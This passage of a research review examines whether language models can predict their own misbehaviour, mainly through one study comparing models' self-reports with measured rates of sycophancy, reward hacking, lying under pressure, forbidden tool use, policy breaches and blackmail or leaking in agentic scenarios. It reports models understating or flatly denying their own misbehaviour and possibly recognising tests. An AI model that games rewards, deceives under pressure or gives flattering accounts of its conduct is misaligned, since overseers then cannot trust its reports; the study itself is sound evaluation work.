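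Researchers can control for style in several ways. The simplest is to show the judge behaviour that has no style, such as option letters or the percentage of cases in which a model gave way. They can also have each model write its own decoy, such as a description of AI assistants in general, so that the real description and the decoy have the same author and differ only in content. Another check is to replace each self-description with unrelated text by the same model, such as a recipe. If the judge can match recipes to behaviour, style is affecting the results, and only accuracy above that level could count in favour of the self-descriptions.

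### Recognising one's own text

Several studies have tested whether models can recognise their own writing, an ability easily confused with self-description. *AwarenessBench* (2026) describes this self-recognition as identifying the author of a text from its statistical regularities, without any memory of having written it. A model that can do this could still be wrong about how often it gives in to users. It could also write a paragraph giving the correct figures for that behaviour and later fail to recognise the paragraph as its own.

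Findings on whether models can recognize their own writing conflict. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed models pairs of news summaries and asked which one they had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of two other models and of people with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also scored above 50%. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. Without training, though, the models did much worse when shown one summary at a time. GPT-4 very rarely identified any summary as its own, even those it had written, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to identify every summary as theirs.

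Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition in ten models. They had each model write "security questions" whose answers would help it identify itself, collected answers from all ten, and filtered out any answer that named a model or its maker. Some models identified their own answers over 90% of the time on particular questions, often because of a characteristic opening, a refusal or unusual formatting. Overall, weaker models tended to choose the answers of stronger ones, while stronger models tended to choose their own. The pattern was similar when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred, which suggests the models were picking the answer they considered best.

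In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten newer models which of the ten had written a given text. Accuracy was between 10% and 11%, and guessing would give 10%. In the set of longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 always named itself. Testing it only on its own writing would have shown perfect self-recognition, so a fair test has to include texts by others.

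The results probably differ partly because the studies used different alternatives. All three models tested by Panickssery and colleagues were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Bai and colleagues used no human texts. A preference for good writing may also have helped GPT-4, since human raters preferred its summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%.

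*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) suggests that models really differ in their ability to recognise their own messages. The researchers looked for an internal signal that marks messages as the model's own in models with publicly available weights. No model without the signal recognised its own messages, and six models with it also failed to. Editing the signal in seven models and modes eliminated recognition in all of them.

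The safest judge for a matching test is a person or model that wrote none of the descriptions. A judge that wrote one might choose its own text because it recognises it or thinks it is better, and that choice could be correct even if the judge never compared the description with the behaviour.

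## Whether a model's answers fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour

In the study by Blandfort and Pawar, models describe themselves only in percentages, which a formula compares with measured behaviour, so writing style can't reveal which model is answering. The study scores each model's predictions against that model's behaviour and then against the other models' behaviour, so an accurate but generic prediction doesn't count as self-knowledge.

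### Nine evaluations and twelve models

Blandfort and Pawar tested models from six companies between June and August 2026. Six are small or medium-sized: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are larger and more capable, and the study treats them as frontier models. It counts each frontier model twice, with and without a reasoning mode in which the model works through a problem in writing before answering, for a total of twelve.

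The nine evaluations cover very different behaviour, though three use the same exam questions. One of these measures how often the model answers correctly. Another is the sycophancy test, in which a user disputes a correct answer. The third tests for a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score should measure. It shows the model how many points each option earns, gives the most points to an option the model believes is wrong, and counts how often the model chooses that option.

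DiscrimEval tests for demographic bias. The model makes yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs or parole, and the researchers compare how often it says yes to a given group with how often it says yes to a 40-year-old white man. MASK counts how often a model under pressure asserts something that it denies when asked neutrally. PropensityBench gives an agent a safe tool and a forbidden one that works equally well, then applies pressure. Two more evaluations use the airline booking agent, one counting forbidden changes to reservations and the other counting how often the agent hands the customer over to a human. The last, agentic misalignment, puts an agent in scenarios where it can use blackmail, leak documents or let someone die.

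The researchers divided the conditions of eight evaluations into a development set and a test set. Of the 57 exam subjects, for example, 34 went into the development set and 23 into the test set. They used the development set to choose the best version of each question, judging by the six smaller models. They then wrote down thirteen claims and the results that would count for or against each, and scored the test set once. The agentic misalignment evaluation has no development set, so they could not tune anything to it.

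The study compared fifteen ways of predicting how often a model misbehaves. Some involve asking the model directly, with varying amounts of information. Others involve asking it which of two situations would make it misbehave more often, asking a different model, or averaging other models' answers or behaviour. Two use only the model's behaviour on newly written practice scenarios.

In the sycophancy test, for example, Llama 3.3 70B answers 20 questions on one exam subject, and the user disputes its answers. If the model gets 16 right and abandons 4 of those, its measured rate for the subject is 25%. (These counts are invented.) The researchers then ask the model for a plain self-report of how many times in 100 such situations it would change its answer, and it responds with 0.

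To get a better-informed prediction, they show the model each of the 20 questions with the user's objection, ask how likely it is to give way, and average the 20 estimates. The cross-model mean is the average of the other models' measured rates in the same subject, used as a prediction that doesn't involve Llama.

After doing this for every subject, the researchers correlate each list of predictions with the measured rates. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation is +0.37 for the cross-model mean and +0.20 for the prediction from the exact questions. The self-report is 0% in every subject and is scored as zero.

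### How much there is to know

A correlation of 0.37 is hard to interpret without knowing how high it could have been. A rate of 4 in 16 is a rough measurement, and a repeat could easily give 2 or 6, so even a model that predicted its true rates exactly wouldn't reach 1.00. The correlation that model would get is the noise ceiling, *c*.

Blandfort and Pawar estimate *c* by simulation. They use the measured rates and the number of trials behind each to simulate two repeats of the evaluation, then correlate the repeats with each other. The average correlation over 300 such pairs is called the reliability, and *c* is its square root. The square root is needed because noise in both repeats lowers the reliability, whereas a perfect prediction has no noise, so only noise in the measured results lowers its correlation. With a reliability of 0.64, *c* is 0.80.

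Twelve models and nine evaluations make 108 combinations, or cells. The researchers dropped 15 of them. In nine, the model never showed the behaviour, so there were no differences to predict. In the other six, reliability was below 0.5. These exclusions depend only on measured behaviour, so they can't favour one way of predicting over another.

The ceiling also goes into the formula for the model-specific share, which is the part of the reliable variation that other models' behaviour doesn't account for:

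model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the cross-model mean. Dividing it by *c* corrects for noise, and squaring the result turns the correlation into a share of variation. If r_pool is 0.60 and *c* is 0.80, the ratio is 0.75 and its square is about 0.56, leaving a model-specific share of about 0.44.

The share is about 0.04 for exam knowledge and 0.10 for reward hacking. It rises to 0.62 for PropensityBench, 0.69 for hand-offs to a human, 0.76 for demographic bias and about 0.97 for breaches of airline policy. These are upper limits on what a model's self-description could capture, since the model may have stable quirks it cannot report.

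When the share is small, failing to find self-knowledge is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Rearranging the formula shows that a predictor using only the shared pattern reaches √(1 − share) of the ceiling. For exam knowledge that is √0.96, or 98%, so perfect self-knowledge could add only the last 2%. For airline policy it is √0.03, or 17%, so perfect self-knowledge could add the other 83% and would be easy to detect.

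The airline test set has only seven conditions. With so few, two unrelated lists will correlate above 0.75 or below −0.75 about one time in twenty. DiscrimEval is better suited to testing for self-knowledge because it has a large model-specific share and 33 test conditions, and a single message contains everything relevant. However, five of the twelve models were excluded because their measured bias was too noisy.

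### What the answers predict

The table gives average correlations with measured behaviour on the test set. "Exact items" means the model could see the actual test material before predicting.

| Evaluation | Test conditions | Self-report | Own answers, exact items | Other models' answers, exact items | Cross-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge | 23 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.62 | +0.83 |
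| Reward hacking | 23 | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.53 | +0.89 |
| Sycophancy | 23 | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 9 | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.17 | +0.73 |
| Forbidden tools (PropensityBench) | 10 | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| Hand-offs to a human | 7 | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
| Demographic bias (DiscrimEval) | 33 | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Airline policy | 7 | +0.01 | +0.11 | +0.24 | −0.09 |
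| Agentic misalignment | 24 | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| All cells | | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.35 | +0.53 |

Plain self-reports barely predict the models' behaviour. The models gave much the same answers when asked again, with a reliability between 0.8 and 0.95, so random variation in the answers doesn't explain this. The short description may have led the models to answer about different situations from the ones in the test, and their answers may have been right for those situations.

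Blandfort and Pawar checked this by having another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and measuring behaviour in them. On sycophancy, self-reports fitted neither the new scenarios nor the original test. On reward hacking and the airline tasks, they fitted the original test better. They fitted the new scenarios better only on DiscrimEval, at +0.53 compared with +0.35 for the original test. A misunderstanding may therefore explain some of the failure on demographic bias, but not the failure in general.

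A model's behaviour in the new scenarios was also a poor predictor of its behaviour in the original test, with a correlation of just +0.14. The measured rates must therefore depend heavily on details that a short description leaves out, so a self-report based on that description had little chance of matching them. The answers that models gave with the exact items in view are a fairer test.

Those answers scored higher, at +0.24. The improvement came from seeing the items. When the researchers explained how the test worked but showed no items, predictions didn't improve overall. On reward hacking, the explanation led some models to deny behaviour they had previously reported. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction, for example, fell from 75% to 0%. Even when models saw the items, answers in a typical cell reached only 27% of the noise ceiling.

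Other models' descriptions of themselves predicted the target model's behaviour better (+0.35) than the target's own answers did, a difference of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19). Answers to a question about capable AI agents in general predicted it about as well (+0.28) as answers to a question about "you".

The comparison with other models' answers is slightly unfair, however, because averaging several answers cancels out some of their individual errors. The +0.35 shows that a model's behaviour can be predicted well without asking that model, but the model's own answer may still contain something specific to it.

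The cross-model mean (+0.53) has a greater advantage because it uses measured behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar use it to separate what models share from what is particular to each, not as a score that self-knowledge has to beat. It scored lowest on airline policy (−0.09), as one would expect if behaviour there is almost entirely particular to each model.

### One model's answers against another's behaviour

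A crossed matrix avoids the problem with averages, because it compares single models with single models. Each row holds one model's answers and each column one model's behaviour, so the diagonal shows how well each model predicted itself. The invented models A and B from the first example would produce this matrix if each described itself perfectly:

| | A's behaviour | B's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
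| A answers "20, 20, 40, 80" | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| B answers "0, 40, 60, 60" | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The self-advantage is the average on the diagonal minus the average off it, here 0.33. If both models had answered "10, 30, 50, 70", all four entries would be 0.91 and the self-advantage would be zero. A model that predicts all models well raises its whole row, and a model that is easy to predict raises its whole column, so neither creates a self-advantage.

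When the real models could see the exact items, their answers fitted their own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25, a self-advantage of 0.02. (The table gives +0.24 rather than +0.27, probably because it counts models that gave the same answer throughout as zero, whereas the matrix leaves them out.) In the development set, Blandfort and Pawar found larger advantages of 0.21 on PropensityBench and 0.17 on exam knowledge, and they predicted that these two would stand out again. On the test set, the advantages were −0.11 and +0.03 respectively.

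Even a large self-advantage might not show that a model has special insight into itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection to earlier self-prediction experiments, that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them. Since a model resembles itself most, it could predict its own behaviour best without any special insight.

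The matrix shows whose behaviour each model's answers about itself fit best. Blandfort and Pawar also had each of the six smaller models predict the behaviour of all six, including itself, by name. On PropensityBench, every model predicted a 0% misbehaviour rate for all six. On exam knowledge the predictions varied, but models scored +0.16 when predicting themselves and +0.15 when predicting others. Llama 3.3 70B scored only +0.07 when predicting its own results, while the other five scored between +0.29 and +0.50 when predicting Llama's results.

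When the researchers repeated this and showed the models the exact exam questions, models' predictions about themselves now correlated with their measured results at +0.41, and their predictions about other named models correlated with those models' results at +0.21. But the predictions about other models correlated more strongly with the predicting model's own results, at +0.28, so the higher figure for self-predictions may not reflect self-knowledge. When Qwen predicts whether Gemini will get a chemistry question right, for example, it probably starts working on the question, and then predicts that Gemini will struggle if the question is hard for Qwen.

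Blandfort and Pawar call this trace an answerer signature. It is a kind of privileged information, because no other model processes the question in quite the same way. But it isn't self-knowledge in the ordinary sense, because it appears just as readily when the question is about someone else.

They attribute most of the apparent self-knowledge to the signature, though their figures suggest it explains less. The rise from +0.21 to +0.28 is only about a third of the full rise to +0.41, and the rest appears only when the question names the model that is answering. But there are good reasons not to rely on that remainder. It comes from the development set, where the crossed matrix also showed an advantage on exam knowledge, the area where models differ least, and that advantage later almost vanished. On PropensityBench, models predicted themselves at +0.27, barely more than the +0.25 that the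 signature alone would give.

A model might still be better than an outsider at making sense of its own past behaviour. To test this, the researchers showed models some of their own measured rates and asked them to predict the rest. The models scored +0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.28 when given the same records. Claude Sonnet 4 may simply be better at reading records, so the researchers had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six, on five evaluations, and told it whose record it was reading.

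Models scored +0.24 with their own records and +0.25 with other models' records. When the same model read both, the difference between its score with its own record and its score with others' was zero overall and between −0.06 and +0.02 on each evaluation. A model with private knowledge to add to its record should have scored higher with its own record than with another model's, but none of the averages show this.

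### Signs of specific knowledge

The best evidence of some specific knowledge is a partial correlation, which tests whether a model's predictions contain anything beyond the pattern shared across models. The researchers take the model's predictions and its measured rates, remove from both whatever the other models' average can predict, and correlate what remains. For example, if a model gives way on law questions more often than that average would suggest, and also predicted a higher rate there than the average would suggest, law raises its partial correlation.

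The partial correlation for plain self-reports was +0.04 (interval −0.06 to +0.14), so there is no sign that these reports are specific to the model. For answers given with the exact items in view, it was +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.20) and positive in 52 of 87 cells. Most of this correlation came from two evaluations, DiscrimEval (+0.15) and sycophancy (+0.21). Blandfort and Pawar had predicted the DiscrimEval result but not the sycophancy result.

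It is encouraging that DiscrimEval is one of them, given how much there is to know about a model's particular biases. But the correlation of 0.12 is small, accounting for about 1.4% of the variation left over. It may not reflect self-knowledge, because the average of a limited set of models won't capture everything that models have in common. A model could infer some of what the average misses from the test items, and its prediction might then be equally true of a model outside the study.

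Some models also gave reliably backwards answers about sycophancy, describing themselves as firm in the subjects where they gave way most. Such answers are still informative if a researcher knows to reverse them. On the development set, Blandfort and Pawar used some subjects to learn whether to reverse a model's answers, then applied the rule to the remaining subjects. This raised the score for one type of question, in which the model compares two sets of test items, from +0.23 to +0.35. On most other evaluations the procedure did more harm than good, and it works only for a model whose behaviour someone has already measured.

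Research on individual responses, rather than rates across many situations, has produced conflicting results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models explained their own behaviour, and models from other families used the explanations to predict what the first models would do. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models, even when the other models were stronger. Access to its own written reasoning could account for some of a model's advantage, but Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't produce written reasoning, also showed the advantage.

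*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no self-advantage after training. It trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on claims about their own behaviour and on claims about each other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other learned to predict its own. Neither study contradicts the self-advantage of 0.02, because a model could explain individual responses well and still be unable to identify the kinds of situation in which it misbehaves most.

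### Larger models

More capable models might know themselves better, but Blandfort and Pawar could compare frontier models with less capable ones only on DiscrimEval and the three exam-based evaluations, because some frontier models behaved too well on the others. In the agentic misalignment scenarios, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action, so there were no differences between conditions to predict. The results don't show whether these models are really that well behaved or recognised the scenarios as tests.

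On the four shared evaluations, frontier models' self-reports were better than smaller models' by 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. When shown the exact items, frontier models scored +0.36 and smaller ones +0.32. The study found no clear improvement with scale, but the results don't rule out a useful one. The researchers had planned to conclude that scale brings no meaningful advantage only if the top of the interval was below 0.05, and it was 0.17.

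Across all twelve entries, self-reports tended to be more accurate for models with higher exam scores, with a correlation of +0.48. Chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong, in either direction, about 12% of the time. The entries also come from only nine models, so they aren't fully independent. A larger group of models might show a real trend.

Answers could become more accurate without becoming more specific to the model, and the figures show no sign of a gain in specificity. Self-advantage, which compares how well a model's answers fit its own behaviour and the smaller models' behaviour, was −0.01 for frontier models without reasoning, +0.03 for frontier models with reasoning, and +0.09 for the smaller models. Reasoning improved the predictions of two of the three frontier models when they could see the exact items, but it also improved predictions about AI agents in general.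 This suggests that reasoning helps a model work out what assistants in general would do with the test material.

Results from these three frontier models may not hold for newer models. To check, a researcher would have to measure a newer model's behaviour and repeat the comparison.

### Failed predictions and remaining limits

Of the thirteen claims that Blandfort and Pawar wrote down in advance, nine held on the test set, one held in part and three failed. The claims that did not fully hold included the expected self-advantage on two evaluations, the claim about scale, and the expectation that practice scenarios would predict behaviour better if the model writing them could see the real test items. Seeing the items had raised the correlation by 0.22 in the development set but made no difference on the test set.

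The researchers' claim about which evaluations would have the largest model-specific shares held only in part, since PropensityBench came fourth instead of in the top two. These failures are a guide to how far to trust figures from the development set, including those for the named models and the answerer signature. The central claims held up better. Other models' answers again matched or beat a model's own, and the overall self-advantage stayed below the researchers' limit of 0.15.

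The averages are more reliable than the individual cells. Each cell covers only 7 to 33 conditions, so a high or low score for one model on one evaluation may well be luck. In the long agentic tasks, the model had only the opening situation to predict from, so a poor score there may reflect the difficulty of predicting a long conversation rather than poor self-knowledge.

The model-specific share also depends on which models are in the study. If researchers added several close relatives of Llama 3.3 70B, the cross-model mean would fit Llama better, so Llama's model-specific share would shrink even though Llama had not changed. Its self-advantage would shrink too, because answers that are true of Llama would also fit its relatives.

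All these correlations concern how situations rank within one model, not how that model compares with others. Blandfort and Pawar's one finding about overall levels is that, averaged over the models, a model's own self-report understates its misbehaviour by almost exactly as much as the other models' self-reports do. They take this as a sign that each model gives the figure any other model would have given.

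But the two averages have to be nearly the same whatever the models answer. Suppose three models predict rates of 10, 20 and 60%, which average 30%. For each model in turn, the other two models' predictions average 40, 35 and 15%, and these also average 30%. The averages would match even if every model predicted its own rate perfectly, so the match is not evidence that the models' predictions about themselves are inaccurate.

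## Asking the same question about AI in general

Researchers can test what the word "you" contributes to a self-report question with a subject swap, which changes whom the question is about but keeps the information in it the same. For example, they ask a model how often it would give way to a user, then ask the same model how often capable AI agents in general would. If the model has information about itself beyond what it has about assistants in general, its answer about itself should fit its own behaviour better than its answer about AI agents does. The same model gives both answers, so neither benefits from a more capable predictor or from averaging over several models.

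Psychologists have made a similar comparison with people. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes experiments in which students predicted what they and their peers would do, and researchers then counted what students did. In *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000), 83% of students said they would buy a daffodil in a charity sale, and the students predicted that 56% of their peers would. Only 43% bought one. Self-predictions were too flattering, but they distinguished those who would act from those who wouldn't about as well as other people's predictions did. In a study of voting, self-predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.51, and predictions by peers who knew five facts about each person correlated at 0.48.

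Another experiment that Dunning describes is closer to the tests of language models, because it varies the situation. A research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces in front of either one student or a group of three. Students predicted that they would be about 90% likely to help in both cases, but they expected the share of other students who helped to fall from 72% when alone to 50% in a group. The actual share fell from 50% to 23%. Their predictions about others were too high but reflected the effect of the group, while their predictions about themselves did not. Dunning's explanation is that people predict their own behaviour from their intentions and other people's from circumstances.

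### Scores with and without "you"

Blandfort and Pawar compared self-report questions about "you" with the same questions about AI agents in general, both with and without the test material. Without it, the generic question asked how many of 100 capable AI agents would take the action if each faced exactly the situation described. Answers about "you" correlated with the model's own behaviour at +0.04, and answers about AI agents at +0.16. The generic question did better on seven of the nine evaluations, though the researchers give no confidence interval for the overall gap.

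When the model could see the exact items, the correlation was +0.24 for "you" and +0.28 for AI agents. The average difference within cells was −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.03. Asking about "you" is therefore unlikely to improve the correlation by more than 0.03, and Blandfort and Pawar had decided in advance that an advantage below 0.05 would be too small to matter.

Some evaluations show large differences, in both directions, that don't appear in the averages. On PropensityBench, where an agent under pressure can use a forbidden tool, the generic question scored +0.43 with the items in view and the question about "you" scored +0.06. On hand-offs to a human, the question about "you" scored +0.22 and the generic question scored +0.02. Both evaluations have few test conditions, so either gap could be partly due to chance.

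### Checking the wording

The original questions differed in more than their subject. The generic version had an extra introductory passage, and it asked about 100 agents instead of 100 situations, which might encourage a more graded answer. Both versions also addressed the model as "you" when describing the situation. A model might therefore have predicted its own behavior and reported that as a forecast about AI agents. In that case the generic answer would also reflect self-knowledge, and the equal scores would be little evidence about whether models have any.

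Blandfort and Pawar tested both possibilities on the development set with the six smaller models. They separately varied the subject of the final question and whether the text before it was about "you" or "an AI assistant". The rewritten descriptions contained the same facts in the same order, at nearly the same length. The table gives the average correlations with the model's own behaviour. The figures differ from those above because they come from different conditions and fewer models.

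| Text before the question | Final question | From a description | With the exact items |
|---|---|---|---|
| About "you" | About "you" | +0.11 | +0.32 |
| About "you" | About a typical AI assistant | +0.19 | +0.37 |
| About "an AI assistant" | About "you" | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| About "an AI assistant" | About a typical AI assistant | +0.06 | +0.38 |
| Original generic version | | +0.18 | +0.34 |

The extra passage and the 100 agents made no difference. Changing only the subject of the final question produced +0.19, almost the same as the original generic version's +0.18.

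The third and fourth rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the subject of the final question, and nothing before that question addresses the model. In both descriptions in the sycophancy version, an assistant has correctly answered a multiple-choice question and the user insists on a different option. The final question is either in how many of 100 such situations "would you change your answer" or how often "a typical capable AI assistant" would. The difference between the two subjects was +0.01 with a description (interval −0.06 to +0.08) and −0.01 with the items (−0.08 to +0.06).

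The result with the items is stronger because both questions predicted behaviour moderately well. Without the items, both barely predicted it, so their tie isn't surprising. Rewriting the description in the third person had lowered the generic question's score from +0.19 to +0.06, and Blandfort and Pawar regard the rewritten description as a poorer prompt.

The ablation also can't stop a model from drawing on its own case. The test items still address the reader as "you", since changing them would have changed the test. A model's generic answer may also carry its answerer signature, the trace of its own attempt at the items. The ablation does show that asking about "you" adds nothing to the generic answer.

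### Policies and frequencies

The swap changes the answers considerably but leaves their accuracy about the same. With the ablation's original wording, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly 0, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question changed. Models gave the same answer in every condition in 14 of the 48 cells when asked about themselves, and in six when asked about the generic subject.

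Blandfort and Pawar read the replies that changed most and concluded that the two questions get different kinds of answer. When asked what it would do, a model tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and gives 0. When asked about a typical assistant, the same model estimates a frequency. In one case it reasoned that an assistant trained on human feedback would give great weight to the user's confidence, and predicted 100. With the items in view, a model answered 0 about itself and a higher number about assistants for 27% of the items, while the reverse happened for only 3%.

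A person who says "I don't eat meat" is describing a policy, and one lapse doesn't make the statement false. But a policy makes a poor forecast because it doesn't vary with the situation, much like the students' 90% in the jigsaw experiment.

The study's rule of scoring identical answers as zero explains only part of why "you" did worse in the first two rows of the table. Leaving out the cells with identical answers would raise the two averages to about 0.16 and 0.22, so about three-quarters of the difference would remain. Some of that may come from lists that are nearly all zeros, which carry little more information than lists that are all zeros.

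The generic answers also differ from the answers about "you" by more than having the zeros filled in. When Blandfort and Pawar averaged each model's item-by-item answers within each condition, the two sets correlated at only +0.43, or +0.59 in the cleanest comparison. Two forecasts can be equally accurate and still disagree about which situations are risky, so the answers about "you" could in principle contain something specific that the generic answers lack.

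For each condition, the researchers subtracted a model's generic answer from its answer about itself, and the other models' average rate from the model's measured rate. They then correlated the two differences, which should correlate positively if a model's self-descriptions reflect how it differs from other assistants. The correlations were −0.02 and +0.02 from descriptions and −0.03 and +0.05 with the items, and every interval included zero. The only notable positive correlation on a single evaluation was +0.22, for sycophancy, but the correlation for exam knowledge in the same comparison was −0.14.

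Averaging a model's two answers didn't help either. On the development set, the average predicted behaviour about as well as the generic answer alone (+0.31 compared with +0.30 when models saw the items). If each answer had contained useful information the other lacked, averaging them should have produced a clearer gain.

### The flattering shift

The word "you" does consistently affect how high the figures are. Studies of flattering self-reports usually compare what models claim with what they do. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), for example, found that 24 models claimed an average altruism of 77.5% but behaved altruistically 65.6% of the time. Eighteen of them overstated their altruism by more than five points. This comparison doesn't show whether the models overrate themselves in particular or AI assistants in general, because it includes no question about assistants.

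On the six evaluations that measure harmful behaviour, answers based on a description were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about "you" than when it was about AI agents in general (interval 11 to 19). When the items were shown, the answers were 9 points lower (7 to 12). The table shows how many percentage points the average prediction was above or below the measured rate. Some differences are off by a point because of rounding.

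| Evaluation | A high rate means | "You", from a description | AI in general, from a description | Difference | Difference with exact items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | misbehaviour | −8 | +5 | −13 | −8 |
| Reward hacking | misbehaviour | −2 | +31 | −32 | −5 |
| Airline policy | misbehaviour | −12 | −5 | −6 | −8 |
| PropensityBench | misbehaviour | −42 | −35 | −6 | −11 |
| MASK | misbehaviour | −34 | −19 | −14 | −13 |
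| Agentic misalignment | misbehaviour | −33 | −17 | −17 | −15 |
| Exam knowledge | correct answers | −8 | −15 | +7 | +2 |
| DiscrimEval | neither good nor bad | −2 | −5 | +3 | 0 |
| Hand-offs to a human | handing over the task | −38 | −11 | −27 | −5 |

The figures shift in the direction that makes the model look good. They rose on exam knowledge, where a high figure is flattering, whereas a simple tendency to give lower figures about oneself would have lowered them there too. On DiscrimEval, where the score is a gap between demographic groups and neither direction is more flattering, it made little or no difference whether the question was about the model itself or AI in general.

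Hand-offs to a human fit this account less well. Passing a customer to a human is often the right thing for an airline agent to do, yet asking about "you" lowered the predicted rate by 27 points. Models may treat a hand-off as a failure to do the job, or they may tend to answer "no" when asked whether they would take an unusual action. That tendency could also account for part of the shift on harmful behaviour. The main evidence against it is the rise on exam knowledge, but that rise shrinks to 2 points when models see the items.

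Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, and they call it descriptive. The claim they wrote down in advance was only that self-reports would not overstate the measured rates on average in any evaluation. That claim held on all eight evaluations it covered.

The more flattering answer is sometimes the more accurate one. On reward hacking, models overestimated by 31 points how often AI agents cheat, but came within 2 points of their own average rate. Across all nine evaluations, the generic question reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7 without the items, and from 9 to 2 with them. But its average absolute error was slightly larger, at 27 points versus 25 without the items and 24 versus 23 with them. Much of its apparent lack of bias comes from overestimates and underestimates cancelling out. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question with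 exact items when nobody can measure the behaviour. This is reasonable if the main concern is false reassurance, but the individual estimates are no more accurate.

Something similar happens when a model answers as a simulated person. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) had models answer questions from a US election survey in the role of respondents. Putting the questions in the third person reduced social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the speaker look good, in eight of nine combinations of question and model. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave less benevolent answers when they predicted another person's choice than when they played that person. The shift in Blandfort and Pawar's study may therefore come partly from answering in the first person, and may not reflect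 a model's opinion of itself in particular. Lehr and colleagues likewise found that models tended to favour the name of whichever model they currently identified as.

### Getting past the denial

If models avoid stating an incriminating figure, a question that doesn't require one might reveal more. Of the methods Blandfort and Pawar tried, paired comparison worked best. They give the model two situations and ask in which it would be more likely to take the action. They repeat this over many pairs, show half of them in the opposite order to cancel any preference for the first option, and turn the choices into a ranking.

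The ranking correlated with behaviour at +0.22, compared with +0.04 for a plain self-report. On PropensityBench, where every model had answered 0 throughout, it reached +0.21. But the score also rose from +0.06 to +0.29 on exam knowledge, where models have no misconduct to deny, so part of the improvement is probably because comparisons are easier than percentages. Showing the exact items didn't raise the overall score further.

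The frontier models did especially well at this with reasoning switched on, scoring between +0.39 and +0.45, compared with +0.01 to +0.26 without it. But a good ranking can still be generic, because a model could produce it from general information about which situations tempt most assistants. When Blandfort and Pawar checked their questions against other models' behaviour, no way of asking showed a clear overall self-advantage.

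They also borrowed the list experiment, which survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. Suppose a model reads a list of harmless behaviours and reports only how many of them it would engage in, and its answers average 2.0 over many runs. The researchers then add "abandon a correct answer when the user objects" to the list, and the average rises to 2.3. The difference implies that the model would abandon its answer about 30% of the time, although no single reply admits to it. (These numbers are invented.)

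The real experiment covered four evaluations and the six smaller models. It used 100 runs for each condition, plus a control list, and accounted for about half of the researchers' calls to collect predictions. The average correlation with behaviour was 0.00, with an interval from −0.09 to +0.10. With so many runs, a substantial hidden signal would probably have appeared. However, the method assumes that a model responds to deniability as a person does, and a model that answers "no" to the sensitive item will give the same count whether or not the item is on the list.

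A related technique uses chance to decide whether the respondent answers truthfully or gives a fixed reply, so that no reply is a clear admission. For one model, it produced a correlation of +0.47 on sycophancy, after the researchers had used other conditions to determine whether to reverse the model's answers. Even then, the correlation came from how often the model gave the fixed reply, not from more candid answers. The denials continued when the questions promised anonymity or were asked in the third person.

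Informal wording had equally inconsistent effects. The researchers rewrote the self-report question in slang and added that models do this all the time. Llama 4 Maverick had originally answered 0 in all 23 PropensityBench conditions. With the new wording, it gave a higher figure in nine of them, and its answers correlated with its behaviour at +0.47. The other models tested responded with flat denial or noise. Pressing models for more admissions generally made the correlations worse, because the extra admissions didn't come in the situations where the models misbehaved most.

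Describing the misbehaviour plainly had the opposite effect from using slang. After an explanation that reward hacking meant choosing a wrong answer for points, DeepSeek V4 Flash's average prediction fell from 44% to 8%, a smaller drop than Gemini's, which fell to 0. Llama 4 Maverick, which had given 14 different figures across the conditions, gave two after the explanation. On PropensityBench, five of the six models still answered 0 in every condition after reading how the pressure on the agent would build up. The explanation improved predictions only on the exam knowledge evaluation.

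In the agentic misalignment scenarios, models still predicted close to 0% almost everywhere, even when they could read the complete instructions and every email, about 12,000 characters for each condition. Their predictions were 33 percentage points too low on average.

### Ignorance, training or concealment

A lack of information about its own conduct could explain why asking a model about "you" doesn't improve the correlations, since the model would have to rely on general information about assistants. But that lack alone should produce the same figure for "you" as for AI in general, so it doesn't explain the flattering shift.

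Training is a plausible source of the shift. Preference tuning may well reward an assistant for denying misconduct, and that habit would produce flat zeros and stronger denials when the question names the offence, even without any knowledge of how the model really behaves. This is an inference from the pattern of answers, because Blandfort and Pawar didn't compare the same models before and after preference tuning.

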